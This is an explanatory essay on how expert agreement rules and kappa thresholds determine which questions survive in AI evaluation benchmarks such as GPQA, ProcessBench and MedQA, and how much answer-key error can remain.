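# How many experts must agree on an answer key, and how much error remains when they do

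## Why experts' agreement stands in for a known answer

An answer key is the list of answers used to mark responses to a question set. Checking the key to a school arithmetic test takes a few minutes and no special knowledge. But the hard question sets that researchers now use to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems contain graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics, and often only a few specialists can work out the right answers. Builders of these sets therefore ask several experts and keep a question only if enough of them give the same answer, using their agreement in place of a proof. Experts can still agree on a wrong answer, and everyone who later uses the set will then mark responses against that error.

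### Questions that nothing else can check

Some tasks can be checked without an expert. For example, a computer can work out who won a finished game of Go. In *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra contrasted Go with "fuzzy tasks", such as giving health advice, which have no simple automatic signal of success. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for labelling records of AI behaviour. Software can test directly whether an output follows a data format, but a subjective feature needs several human raters, who will often disagree.

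An expert-level science question is supposed to have one definite answer, but the only way to reach it may be a long derivation, and the only way to check that derivation is for another competent person to go through it or redo it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions whose official solutions are not public, so their reviewers had to solve the questions themselves to obtain reference answers. Each question went to a single specialist, so each reference answer rests on one person's derivation and a review by the project team.

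Medical researchers have faced this problem for longer. To measure how accurate a diagnostic test is, they need to know which patients are really ill, and for most conditions no error-free test exists. One solution is to let a panel of experts decide. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that did so. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 29 used two members and 18 used three; the largest panel had nine. Only 29 of the 81 reported how the panel handled disagreements. The reviewers found neither theory nor practical guidance on the best way to run a panel, which suggests that researchers chose two or three members more because of custom and cost than because they had calculated how much error would remain.

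### What depends on the key in oversight research

Wrong answer keys are especially harmful in research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as supervision that stays reliable even when a model has important knowledge or abilities its supervisors lack. To test a supervision method, an experimenter needs a more reliable way to judge answers than the supervisor has.

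Cotra's proposal for getting a known answer is called "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants then try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help or access to anything experts have written. At the end, the experts judge how well the participants did.

In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which draws on practice exams from high school to professional level, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. For QuALITY they had five minutes, which was not enough time to read the story. When they could question a chat assistant, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than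 they did unaided.

Each of those percentages counts matches with a key. When the key is wrong, a participant who spots the model's mistake and answers correctly loses a point, while one whom the model persuades to give the key's wrong answer gains a point. These experiments are largely meant to detect when people are misled, so scoring misled participants as correct undermines the measurement where it matters most. The risk is greater when the questions are harder. *Safetywashing* (2024) names GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, alongside QuALITY as a common choice for oversight experiments. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the set of annotated mathematical solutions in *PROCESSBENCH* with the same research in mind.

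### Terms

The following terms keep the stages of the work apart:

- Question writer: the expert who composes a question and usually proposes its answer.
- Validator: an expert who answers or checks a question that someone else wrote.
- Agreement rule: the condition for keeping a question, such as two of two or three of five experts giving the same answer.
- Yield: the share of candidate questions that an agreement rule keeps.
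- Joint error: agreement of two or more experts on the same wrong answer.
- Residual key error, with the symbol *e*: the share of kept questions whose key is wrong.

An agreement rule is good at removing mistakes made by only one expert. If the writer's answer is wrong and the validators work out the right one, they contradict the key and the rule removes the question. A wrong key survives when enough experts choose the same wrong answer, perhaps because they learned from the same sources or were misled in the same way. This joint error occurs on individual questions, and *e* measures how much of it remains in the finished set.

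### Three different faults that people call errors

Published error figures for a question set often combine wrong keys, ambiguous or unanswerable questions, and right answers marked wrong by the grader (the person or program that compares a response with the key). Only wrong keys count towards *e*.

The audit by Ansari and colleagues gives clear examples of each. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a large set written by subject experts, concerns the angles at which two observers see four stars. It asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ₁₄ to 1 − cos θ₃₄. The key gave −√2, but the correct value is 2 − √2. The reviewer found that the derivation was correct and the mistake was in the last step of arithmetic. Suspecting the error didn't require great expertise, because 1 minus a cosine is never negative, so the ratio can't be negative either. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026)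 describes mistakes from older sets that reappeared unchanged in newer ones, sometimes in many variants, after the source label had come to be treated as settled.

An unanswerable question has no correct key. One question in the PRISM-Physics set asks for an electron's time of flight and offers three values, but gives no distance or timing data; its key is 33 nanoseconds. Ambiguity can be harder to see. A CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common spin conventions applies, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Joshua Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, point out that a builder can keep a question and relabel it if only the solution is wrong. An ambiguous question has to be rewritten or removed.

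Grader errors arise later, when someone uses the set. In one physics question, the key gives the tension in a rope as √6P/18, where P is a weight. A model answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the grading program gave it zero. No rule about how many experts must agree can prevent this, because the question and the key are both sound.

A figure that combines wrong keys with other faults can be misleading. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues had a language model review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then inspected the results by hand. About 30 questions were invalid. Of these, about 28 (93.3%) had grading issues, such as a program that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", one (3.3%) was ambiguous, and one (3.3%) had a wrong key. The wrong-key rate was therefore about 1%, although about 30%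 of the questions were invalid.

Ansari and colleagues pooled 308 cases from six physics sets and attributed 194 to benchmark errors, 95 to grader errors and 19 to mistakes by the model. Benchmark errors include ambiguous and underspecified questions, so 194 is not a count of wrong keys. The proportions also do not describe the full sets, because 250 of the 308 cases were questions on which graders had already rejected a model's answer.

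The boundaries between the faults are also partly a matter of judgement. In the same audit, two reviewers independently classified 196 of those 250 cases and chose different labels for 56 of them (29%). A question about a damped spring shows how this can happen. It asks whether an underdamped particle can ever return to equilibrium sooner than a critically damped one. The key's answer is no. The reviewer judged that wrong for the question as written, but added that the writer may have meant a return without overshooting, in which case the wording is at fault. Anyone who reports a value of *e* has to say how they counted such cases.

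### What the yield leaves open

If we set aside ambiguous questions, a candidate question is either sound (it has one right answer and the key gives it) or has a bad key, and the agreement rule either keeps or drops it. The rule works as intended when it keeps a sound question or drops one with a bad key. Dropping a sound question wastes the work that went into it, and this probably happens most with difficult questions, where competent validators make mistakes most often. Keeping a question with a bad key adds to *e*.

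The builder sees only two sums of these four numbers, how many questions were kept and how many were dropped. Suppose that 16 of 20 candidate questions are sound, the other four have bad keys, and a rule keeps 14 of the 20. The following two cases both fit these totals.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions kept | 14 | 11 |
| Sound questions dropped | 2 | 5 |
| Bad keys kept | 0 | 3 |
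| Bad keys dropped | 4 | 1 |
| Yield | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Residual key error *e* | 0 of 14 (0%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

In case A the rule removed all four bad keys. In case B it removed one of the four, along with five good questions. The yield is 70% in both. A real builder would not know that the pool began with four bad keys, but even that number would not distinguish the cases, because together with the two sums it still leaves one of the four outcomes free to vary.

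A low yield therefore does not show that the remaining questions are clean. A strict rule may drop many questions because their keys were bad, or because the questions were hard and the validators were tired. To find out which, someone has to recheck questions that passed or use the validators' individual answers.

### Three ways of agreeing

How much weight those individual answers deserve depends on how the experts reached them. Experts can answer blind, without seeing the key or each other's work. They can also review a proposed answer and approve it, or discuss the question until they agree. If the record includes only the fact that three experts agreed, readers can't tell which method they used.

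A validator who guesses on a four-option question without seeing the key will match a wrong key one time in four. If the builder shows the key and asks whether it looks right, the same validator may defer to it every time. When the answer is free-form, such as a formula, a blind guess has almost no chance of matching. A blind match counts as evidence because it could easily have failed to occur, whereas approval requires only that the validator notice nothing wrong. Blind answering keeps experts from influencing one another's answers, but it does not remove misconceptions they share.

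Many checks fall short of this standard. For two of the six physics sets, Ansari and colleagues asked each reviewer to outline an approach before reading any reference solution, which is a partial safeguard. For the other four, reviewers saw the reference solution, the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review along with the question. ProcessBench's annotators also had reference solutions. Showing reviewers a solution is practical because judging one is quicker than producing one, but their approval then cannot count as a separate derivation of the answer.

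Medical researchers call one of the resulting distortions diagnostic review bias, which arises when panel members already know an earlier diagnosis while they set the reference diagnosis. Another, incorporation bias, arises when the panel uses the result of the test being evaluated. The trial protocol *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, which compares two kinds of bowel scan, explains that a panel may make the scans look more accurate than they are if it sees them, but may get the diagnosis wrong if it does not. Question builders face much the same tradeoff, because a validator without the writer's derivation will sometimes fail on a sound question, so fewer questions are accepted.

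Discussion raises agreement among experts, sometimes by a lot. Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, gave three clinicians written descriptions of 11 patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease and asked each to judge the syndrome, its cause and its course over two years. Working alone, the three agreed on 52% of these judgements on average. After a meeting with a facilitator, they agreed on 94%. Their average confidence in the diagnoses was 85% both before and after the meeting.

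The experts received no new clinical information at the meeting. Some of the rise in agreement may well reflect real correction, as when one expert reminds another of a finding in the notes, and the pilot covered only 11 cases. Still, agreement nearly doubled while the experts became no more confident in their conclusions, and one of the three thought the members had not taken part equally in the discussion. Once experts have reached a common answer through discussion, their three matching votes provide little more independent evidence than the argument that persuaded them.

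The 52% is on record because the clinicians submitted their individual answers through an online form that locked them before the meeting. Someone building a question set can likewise lock the blind answers, apply the agreement rule to them, and then hold a discussion to repair the questions that failed.

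## How many questions survive each agreement rule

How many questions survive an agreement rule depends mainly on how often a single expert gets a sound question right and how many experts must do so. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate, and the published records of several question sets show where it is wrong.

### Unanimous rules

Suppose that every question in a pool is sound and that each expert, working alone, answers correctly with probability *p*. Suppose also that experts who make mistakes make different ones, so that two wrong answers almost never match. A rule that requires all *k* of *k* experts to agree then keeps a question only when every one of them is right:

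yield ≈ *p* × *p* × … × *p* (*k* times) = *p*ᵏ

If *p*, the chance that an expert is right, is 0.8, a two-of-two rule keeps 0.8² = 64% of the questions, a three-of-three rule keeps 51% and a five-of-five rule keeps 33%. This pool contains no bad keys, so every question that a rule drops is a good one.

In a real pool, only a share *s* of the questions is sound, so the estimate falls to *s* × *p*ᵏ. Questions with wrong keys raise it slightly when validators make the same mistake as the writer.

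### Majority rules and rules that add experts

Under a majority rule, a question can pass even if some experts are wrong. With a two-of-three rule, it passes if all three experts are right (*p*³) or if exactly one is wrong, which can happen in three ways (3*p*²(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.8, that comes to 0.512 + 0.384, or about 90%. The same calculation gives 94% for a three-of-five rule.

Some builders start with three experts and add a fourth, and then a fifth, only if no three agree yet. This "three of up to five" rule keeps the same questions as asking all five at once and requiring three to agree, because two different answers can't both get three of five votes. At *p* = 0.8, the first three experts agree on 51% of questions, a fourth settles another 31% and a fifth another 12%, so each question needs fewer than four experts on average, instead of five.

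The following yields assume that all questions are sound and that wrong answers never match.

| Rule | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two validators | 81% | 64% | 36% |
| Three of three validators | 73% | 51% | 22% |
| Five of five validators | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Two of three validators | 97% | 90% | 65% |
| Three of five, or three of up to five | 99% | 94% | 68% |
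| At least one of two validators matches the writer | 99% | 96% | 84% |

A high yield under a lenient rule is weak evidence of how accurate the individual experts were. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a set of chemistry questions, at least five of eight experts chose the key's answer on 94.0% of the 600 questions they tried blind. Eight people who were each right only 80% of the time would meet the same rule on 94.4% of questions, but all eight would agree on only 17%. The 600 questions had already passed an automated screening, so 94.0% is not the yield from an unscreened pool.

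### Whether the writer counts

"Three experts agreed" can mean that three validators matched the key, or that two did and the writer counted as the third. At *p* = 0.8, a sound question passes the first rule 51% of the time and the second 64% of the time. Counting the writer also makes majority rules easier to pass. With five votes, a sound question needs matches from three of five validators, or from two of four if the writer holds the fifth vote, which raises the yield from 94% to 97%.

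The last row of the table shows the most lenient rule. Two of three votes must agree, including the writer's, so a question survives if one validator agrees with the writer.

For the story-comprehension questions in *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) counted the writer's answer as a vote but never let it break a tie. Three or five validators read each story without a time limit, and a question stayed if one answer had more than half of the votes and most validators called the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4%) met both conditions. The majority's answer differed from the writer's in about 4% of cases. Pang and colleagues relabeled these questions, and dropping them instead would have lowered the yield.

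### Why real yields fall more slowly

The formula *p*ᵏ assumes that all questions are equally difficult. Suppose instead that experts are always right on one half of the pool and right 60% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 0.8, but the yields change.

| Rule | Every question at 0.8 | Half at 1.0, half at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 64% | 68% |
| Three of three | 51% | 61% |
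| Five of five | 33% | 54% |
| Two of three | 90% | 82% |
| Three of five | 94% | 84% |

Each validator who answers correctly makes it more likely that the question is easy. In the mixed pool, the first validator is right on 80% of questions. Easy questions are over-represented among those that survive, so the second validator is right on 85% of the questions the first got right, and the third is right on 89% of the questions the first two got right. For two validators, the yield is exactly the square of the average *p* plus the variance of *p* across questions, here 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

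Majority rules keep fewer questions in a mixed pool than the simple formula predicts. They keep questions on which one expert slipped, but they often can't keep questions that many experts find hard. The choice between a strict and a lenient rule therefore matters less in a mixed pool. Moving from three of five to five of five lowers yield by 30 percentage points, instead of the 61 that the formula predicts.

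Stricter rules also leave questions that are easier on average. In this example, the easy half makes up 82% of the questions that survive a three-of-three rule and 93% of those that survive a five-of-five rule. A very strict rule therefore works partly against the aim of building a hard test.

### The same pool under two thresholds

When a dataset's builders publish the individual votes, readers can work out how many questions a different agreement rule would have kept. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, asked crowdworkers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For about 57,000 pairs, they combined the label from the pair's author with labels from four other workers and required at least three of the five to match. About 98% of the pairs passed. All five labels matched on only 58.3%,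 so requiring unanimity would have lowered the share of pairs kept by about 40 percentage points.

Individual labels in that corpus matched the majority 89.0% of the time, and 0.89⁵ is 56%, close to the 58.3% observed. The comparison is rough because every label also helps decide the majority, but *p*ᵏ seems to work fairly well for short, everyday items.

The three-of-up-to-five rule works much less well for hard mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave experts step-by-step solutions written by language models and asked them to find the earliest wrong step, or to report that there was none. Only the annotators counted towards the three, not the model that wrote the solution. About 30% of the solutions never got three matching judgements and were dropped. The problems came from four sources, ranging from grade-school questions (GSM8K) to Olympiad-level questions (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).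 For the remaining solutions, the shares settled by the first three experts, by the fourth and by the fifth were as follows.

| Source of the problem | Solution contains an error: 3/3, 3/4, 3/5 | Solution is correct: 3/3, 3/4, 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7%, 21.3%, 12.1% | 95.9%, 3.6%, 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4%, 24.4%, 16.2% | 91.9%, 4.7%, 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8%, 24.1%, 23.1% | 85.0%, 9.1%, 5.9% |
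| Omni-MATH | 47.8%, 25.6%, 26.6% | 80.1%, 13.7%, 6.2% |

Experts agree less often on harder problems. They also agree less often on solutions that contain an error, probably because they must then choose the same step out of many, while there is only one way to report that a solution is correct. Agreement that a solution is correct is also a little easier to reach by accident, since everyone who overlooks a mistake gives that same answer.

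These shares, weighted by group size, imply that the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. Those solutions were about 70% of the total, so a stricter three-of-three rule would have kept roughly 46% of the total. A constant *p* of 0.77 gives the same figure (0.77³ ≈ 46%), but at that *p* the rule they used should have kept 92% of the solutions, and it kept 70%. Adding experts produced agreement in far fewer cases than it would have if the first disagreements had been random slips.

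The mismatch also appears within the hardest group, the Omni-MATH solutions with errors, so mixing easy and hard sources can't be its only cause. If *p* were constant, the number of solutions settled by the fourth expert would be 3(1 − *p*) times the number settled by the first three, and the number settled by the fifth would be 2(1 − *p*) times the number settled by the fourth. The observed ratios are 0.54 and 1.04, which imply *p* values of 0.82 and 0.48. No single value fits both, so some solutions in this group must have been much harder to judge than others.

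### Agreement after discussion, or with the answer in view

In *LSR-BEN*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar set for science and logic problems. Three annotators marked each solution, and two matching judgements were enough to keep it. This rule dropped about 15% of the solutions, half as many as the rule Zheng and colleagues used. The simple formula predicts that it would drop more, because two of three is harder to pass than three of five at any fixed *p* above one half.

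The most likely reason is that the annotators exchanged arguments before the final count. When the first three judgements did not all match, each annotator saw the others' answers and reasons, and could accept a different answer or argue against it. If they still disagreed, a second round followed. A solution failed the rule only if all three still gave different answers. Sun and colleagues also let annotators skip material they did not feel competent to judge, which removes some mistakes before anyone counts votes.

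After these rounds, the share of kept solutions on which all three annotators agreed ranged by subject from 72.0% (mixed-form logic) to 92.1% (inductive logic). The average across subjects is about 81%, although the total in the same table is 76.4%. As in the mathematical set, annotators disagreed more about solutions with mistakes. In physics, they were unanimous on 93.4% of correct solutions and 79.9% of those containing a mistake. All these figures measure agreement after discussion, so *p* can't be calculated from them. For the same reason, if one group of annotators has a yield of 85% after discussion and another has 70% without it, we can't tell from the yields which group was better.

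An even larger share of questions survives when reviewers start from a proposed answer. In *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of questions with several correct options each, reviewers saw the reference answer beside four answers from language models, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. The review removed 47 of 1,650 questions (2.8%) for ambiguity or disagreement and 46 for other quality problems. Earlier filtering had already removed some bad questions, but losing under 3% to ambiguity or disagreement would still be surprising if the reviewers had worked out every answer themselves.

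### Counting an admitted mistake as agreement

GPQA is a graduate-level science question set whose builders tried to separate validators' mistakes from bad questions. They had two experts in the relevant field answer every question. Across all submitted questions, these validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, which left up to 35% of the questions in doubt.

The builders then read all the validators' comments. In a quarter of the cases where a validator had chosen a different answer, the validator explained how they had gone wrong. Counting these cases as agreement adds about 9 percentage points (a quarter of 35%) and brings the agreement rate to 74%.

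GPQA Diamond, the subset that most evaluations use, includes a question if both validators answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. If the two validators' results were independent, requiring both to be correct would keep 0.65² = 42% of the submissions. Allowing one such mistake adds another 11%, bringing the total to about 54%. The real figure probably differs, because questions vary in difficulty and writers could revise a question after the first validation.

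This concession keeps good questions that a strict rule would discard, but it weakens the evidence a little. The 65% comes from blind agreement, while the extra 9 points come from validators who gave their approval after learning the writer's answer.

A builder has a financial reason to keep those questions. GPQA cost about $120,000, excluding the salary of the researcher who ran the project. Experts earned almost $100 an hour. A typical question took roughly half an hour to write, 15 minutes for each of two expert validations, and 20 minutes for each of three attempts by non-experts, whose failures showed that the question was hard. Each candidate question therefore took about two hours of paid time and cost about $200.

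At those prices, an additional validator costs only $25 per candidate, but the questions discarded because of that validator cost much more. With *p* = 0.8, each question kept costs about $310 with two validators ($200 / 0.64), about $440 with three ($225 / 0.512), and roughly $840 with five. Differences in difficulty would make the increase smaller, for the reason given above.

### The same rule with better-informed validators

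Yield can also change when the rule and the validators stay the same. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians answer each of 319 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They called a question "reliable" if at least one clinician's answer matched the key. As they point out, this amounts to a two-of-three rule that counts the question's author as one of the three and requires the majority to agree on the author's answer.

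Even this lenient rule removed 97 questions and left 222, or 69.6%. The questions were unusually difficult because Recchia and colleagues had chosen them so that GPT-4 answered 80% incorrectly according to the key. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, yet each matched the key only 50.7% to 58.8% of the time.

They didn't see the key, but they did see GPT-4's answer and its argument, because their main task was to criticise it. Only after the first 149 questions, before the last 170, did the researchers tell them that the model scored only 20% on this material. The share of reliable questions then rose from 63.1% to 75.3%.

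Almost all of the change came from the one clinician who answered every question. This clinician matched the key on 45.6% of the first batch and 57.6% of the second, and agreed with the model less often in the second. The other clinicians, who shared the remaining work, stayed at about 54%. The batches contained different questions, so the warning may not explain the whole difference. But it seems likely that plausible wrong arguments had led this clinician away from the key, and that some of the 55 questions rejected from the first batch would have passed if the warning had come earlier.

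The MedQA figures also show the effect of uneven difficulty on a small scale. Across the set, the first clinician matched the key on about 166 questions and the second on about 172. Since at least one matched on 222, both must have matched on 116. A two-of-two rule would therefore have kept 36% of the questions, more than the 28% expected if the clinicians' answers were independent. A rule requiring only one match would have kept 70%, less than the expected 78%. The mixed pool above differs from the formula in the same way.

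### Bad questions, weak validators or hard questions

Bad questions, weak validators and hard questions all lower the yield, but several independent answers to each question can partly separate these causes. Careless validators' mistakes are scattered across the whole pool, whereas all validators tend to fail a bad question. They also tend to fail a very hard question, or one that depends on knowledge the whole panel lacks. The pattern of votes can therefore help identify problem questions, but it can't distinguish wrong questions from difficult ones.

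Most builders try to screen out weak validators in advance. Zheng and colleagues required their annotators to pass a proficiency exam, and Sun and colleagues set a competency test. Pang and colleagues removed any worker whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round. But meeting these standards doesn't guarantee that someone can handle the hardest material. Zheng and colleagues gave their doctoral-level mathematics annotators reference solutions because the annotators became hesitant when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. They acknowledge that the solutions they discarded may have been for some of the most challenging problems, so the finished set may be easier than the pool it came from.

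To measure difficulty separately, Pang and colleagues gave a different group of readers only 45 seconds to find the answer. A question counted as hard if most of these readers got it wrong but careful readers could answer it. Validators, who also answered the questions themselves, judged 92.8% of the hard questions and 95.1% of the easy ones to be answerable and unambiguous, which suggests that difficulty and ambiguity are related but far from identical.

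Hard questions that passed the rule once did not always pass again. When three new readers answered a sample of kept questions, their majority matched the key on 97.0% of the easy questions but only 89.1% of the hard ones. Some of those mismatches may be due to wrong keys. Others presumably occurred on sound questions because the new panel was weaker, and a builder who had used that panel first would have discarded those questions.

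The GPQA builders relied on validators' comments about their own mistakes, which can show that a question is good even though someone got it wrong. The absence of such a comment is harder to interpret, because a validator who never noticed their mistake leaves the same record as one who was right. Comments that express doubt can also help identify unreliable questions. When Recchia and colleagues had new experts review the 198 Diamond questions, they marked seven as unreliable, and for several of those an original validator had already questioned the answer.

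Neither clinician matched the answer key on 97 MedQA questions, and Recchia and colleagues left these out of their main results. They did not settle the cause. Both clinicians might have been wrong, the key might have been wrong, or doctors trained for British practice might have answered differently from the American question writers.

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports a separate check of the MedQA test set that makes it unlikely that wrong keys explain most of the 97. At least three US physicians answered each question and assessed its key. Requiring a unanimous vote of a three-person committee excluded 2.9% of questions for probable key errors, 3.8% for missing information and 0.7% for having more than one correct answer. Wrong keys are probably more common among questions that GPT-4 failed, since a capable model will often be marked wrong when the key is wrong,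 but they would have to be about ten times as common to account for a 30% loss.

In that check, the physicians voted on which questions to remove, so requiring unanimity kept more questions rather than fewer. Up to 20.9% of questions were removed when a simple majority was enough, compared with about 7% under the unanimous rule. A statement that a panel "required unanimous agreement" is therefore ambiguous unless it also specifies what the panel had to agree on.

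Validators can also record why they reject a question. For *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that combine several pieces of evidence, two screeners coded a reason for each rejection, such as conflicting evidence or a key that the evidence contradicts. They gave the same reason for 79.2% of the 322 questions that both rejected. Each screener recorded only one reason per question, the first that applied in a fixed order that put an incorrect key last. A question with both conflicting evidence and a wrong key therefore counted only as conflicting evidence, so a tally of these codes would understate the number of wrong keys.

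*BioEVAL* (2026), a set of bioengineering questions, added an expert review after the first selection. Its builders ran 21 language models on 380 questions and sent those that nearly all the models answered differently from the key to experts in other research groups. Such disagreement could mean that a question is hard, ambiguous or open to another defensible answer, or that its key is wrong. The experts could recommend keeping, revising or removing each question, and the builders preferred revising to removing when the votes allowed it. They also counted an answer without any comment as a vote to keep the question, which raises the number of questions kept.

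## Filtering by a kappa level

A rule such as two of two or three of five applies to each question separately. Some builders instead require the experts' agreement across the whole set, corrected for chance, to reach a level such as 0.6 or 0.8. They usually measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which helps in judging how consistently a panel works. But kappa doesn't identify the bad questions, and its link to the accuracy of the key depends on assumptions that often fail.

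### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who each approve 90% of questions at random, without reading them, will still agree on 82% of them. Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to take out this kind of agreement:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each used every answer as often as before but assigned the answers to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

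Four experts in insurance claims checked part of *InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of synthetic claims. They judged whether individual policy rules were true or false for each claim, working in two pairs without seeing the reference labels. One pair's 5,091 judgements were distributed as follows:

| | Expert C: true | Expert C: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert D: true | 3,167 | 310 | 3,477 |
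| Expert D: false | 133 | 1,481 | 1,614 |
| Total | 3,300 | 1,791 | 5,091 |

Experts C and D agreed on 3,167 + 1,481 = 4,648 judgements, so p_o is 0.913. C answered "true" 64.8% of the time and D 68.3%. By chance they would both say "true" on 0.648 × 0.683 = 44.3% of items and both say "false" on 0.352 × 0.317 = 11.2%, which makes p_e about 0.554. Kappa is therefore (0.913 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554) = 0.805.

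Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For two raters who sort many items into categories, it is usually close to kappa. It also allows any number of raters, missing answers, and scales on which small disagreements count less than large ones, so it suits question sets in which different validators answer different questions.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different p_e. With two categories, its p_e is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items the raters put in one of them. As one answer becomes dominant, this term shrinks towards 0 while the p_e in kappa rises towards 1, so the two measures can differ greatly on the same data.

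### Where the cut-offs come from

The most common labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They introduced these labels to describe the results of an example in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They did not base the bands on the consequences of mistakes or on a comparison with true diagnoses.

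Klaus Krippendorff's thresholds have a similar history. His textbook *Content Analysis* (1980) describes a policy that he and his colleagues followed in a 1969 study of television. They relied on a variable only if its reliability was above 0.8, and drew only tentative conclusions from variables between 0.67 and 0.8. He suggested that others might use this as a guideline, and later stressed that the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. Researchers now often cite 0.667 as if it were a general pass mark.

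Psychiatrists have used more lenient labels. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, Regier and colleagues (2013) called a kappa between 0.40 and 0.59 "good" and one between 0.60 and 0.79 "very good". A kappa of 0.42 is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale, good on the DSM-5 scale, and too low for even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's standard. None of these conventions justifies a threshold of 0.6 or 0.8, so a builder who sets one has to justify it by how much error the set's users can tolerate.

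### What a failed threshold removes

Kappa describes a batch of questions, so it can't be used to accept or reject a single one. If two experts both answer "B" to one question, p_o and p_e are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. If they give different answers, both terms are 0 and so is kappa. The comparison with chance is meaningful only across many questions.

When agreement falls below the threshold, the builder has to drop or repair something larger than a single question, such as a subject category, a scoring criterion, a rater whose answers rarely match the others', or an entire batch. Krippendorff's television policy, for example, applied to variables, not to individual programmes.

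In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, and Regier and colleagues obtained usable kappas for 15 adult and eight child diagnoses. Five were very good, nine good, six "questionable" (0.20 to 0.39) and three "unacceptable" (below 0.20). A strict cut-off of 0.4 would therefore have removed nine of the 23 diagnoses, and a cut-off of 0.667 at least 18. The manual's task force withdrew one proposed diagnosis in the lowest group, mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, but kept major depressive disorder, whose kappa was only 0.28. It evidently considered more than kappa, as a psychiatric manual needs to cover major depression.

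A builder who wants to judge individual items needs a different threshold. In *A Quantitative Approach to Content Validity* (1975), Charles Lawshe had panel members say whether each test item was essential to the job the test was meant to cover. His content validity ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), where n of the N members call the item essential. The minimum ratio depends on the size of the panel, because a few people can easily agree by chance. All five members of a five-person panel must call the item essential, but nine of ten, 15 of 20 or 26 of 40 are enough. Members who decided by tossing a coin would reach each of these numbers less than 5% of the time.

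Mary Lynn's *Determination and Quantification of Content Validity* (1986), written for nursing researchers, sets a similar rule. With five experts or fewer, all of them must rate the item relevant. On larger panels, some can disagree as long as about 78% rate it relevant.

These thresholds concern relevance, and their exact values don't apply to answer keys. On a question with four options, a guessing validator matches the key one time in four, not one in two as with a coin toss. Two guessing validators would both match it one time in 16, and three would all match it one time in 64, so small panels can rule out guessing quite well.

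### When nearly every decision is the same

In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, Khan and Farea (2026) built a set of queries for testing AI agents that use business software. Two annotators judged whether to keep each of 251 candidate queries. They agreed on 250 (99.6%), but kappa was only 0.665, just below the 0.667 mark.

This review added 249 queries to the set, which implies that both annotators kept 249, both rejected one, and they split on one. Because nearly every decision was "keep", the annotators would agree on 98.8% of the candidates by chance. Kappa is their agreement above chance as a share of the remaining 1.2%: (0.9960 − 0.9881) / (1 − 0.9881) = 0.665.

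The kappa value depends almost entirely on two queries, so a cut-off applied to this batch would mostly have tested how the annotators judged those two. If both annotators had kept the query they both rejected, they would still have agreed on 250 of 251 queries, but kappa would have been 0. If they had agreed on the disputed query, kappa would have been 1.

The high raw agreement isn't strong evidence either. One annotator was a human author and the other was Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and both saw suggested labels. Khan and Farea point out that the result measures agreement on corrections and overstates how independent the labels are.

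*High agreement but low kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes the problem, which can arise in ordinary data. Suppose two experts are each right 95% of the time about whether to keep a question, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 90.5% of questions whatever share of the pool deserves to be kept, but the chance-corrected measures vary with that share.

| Share that deserve to be kept | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
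|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
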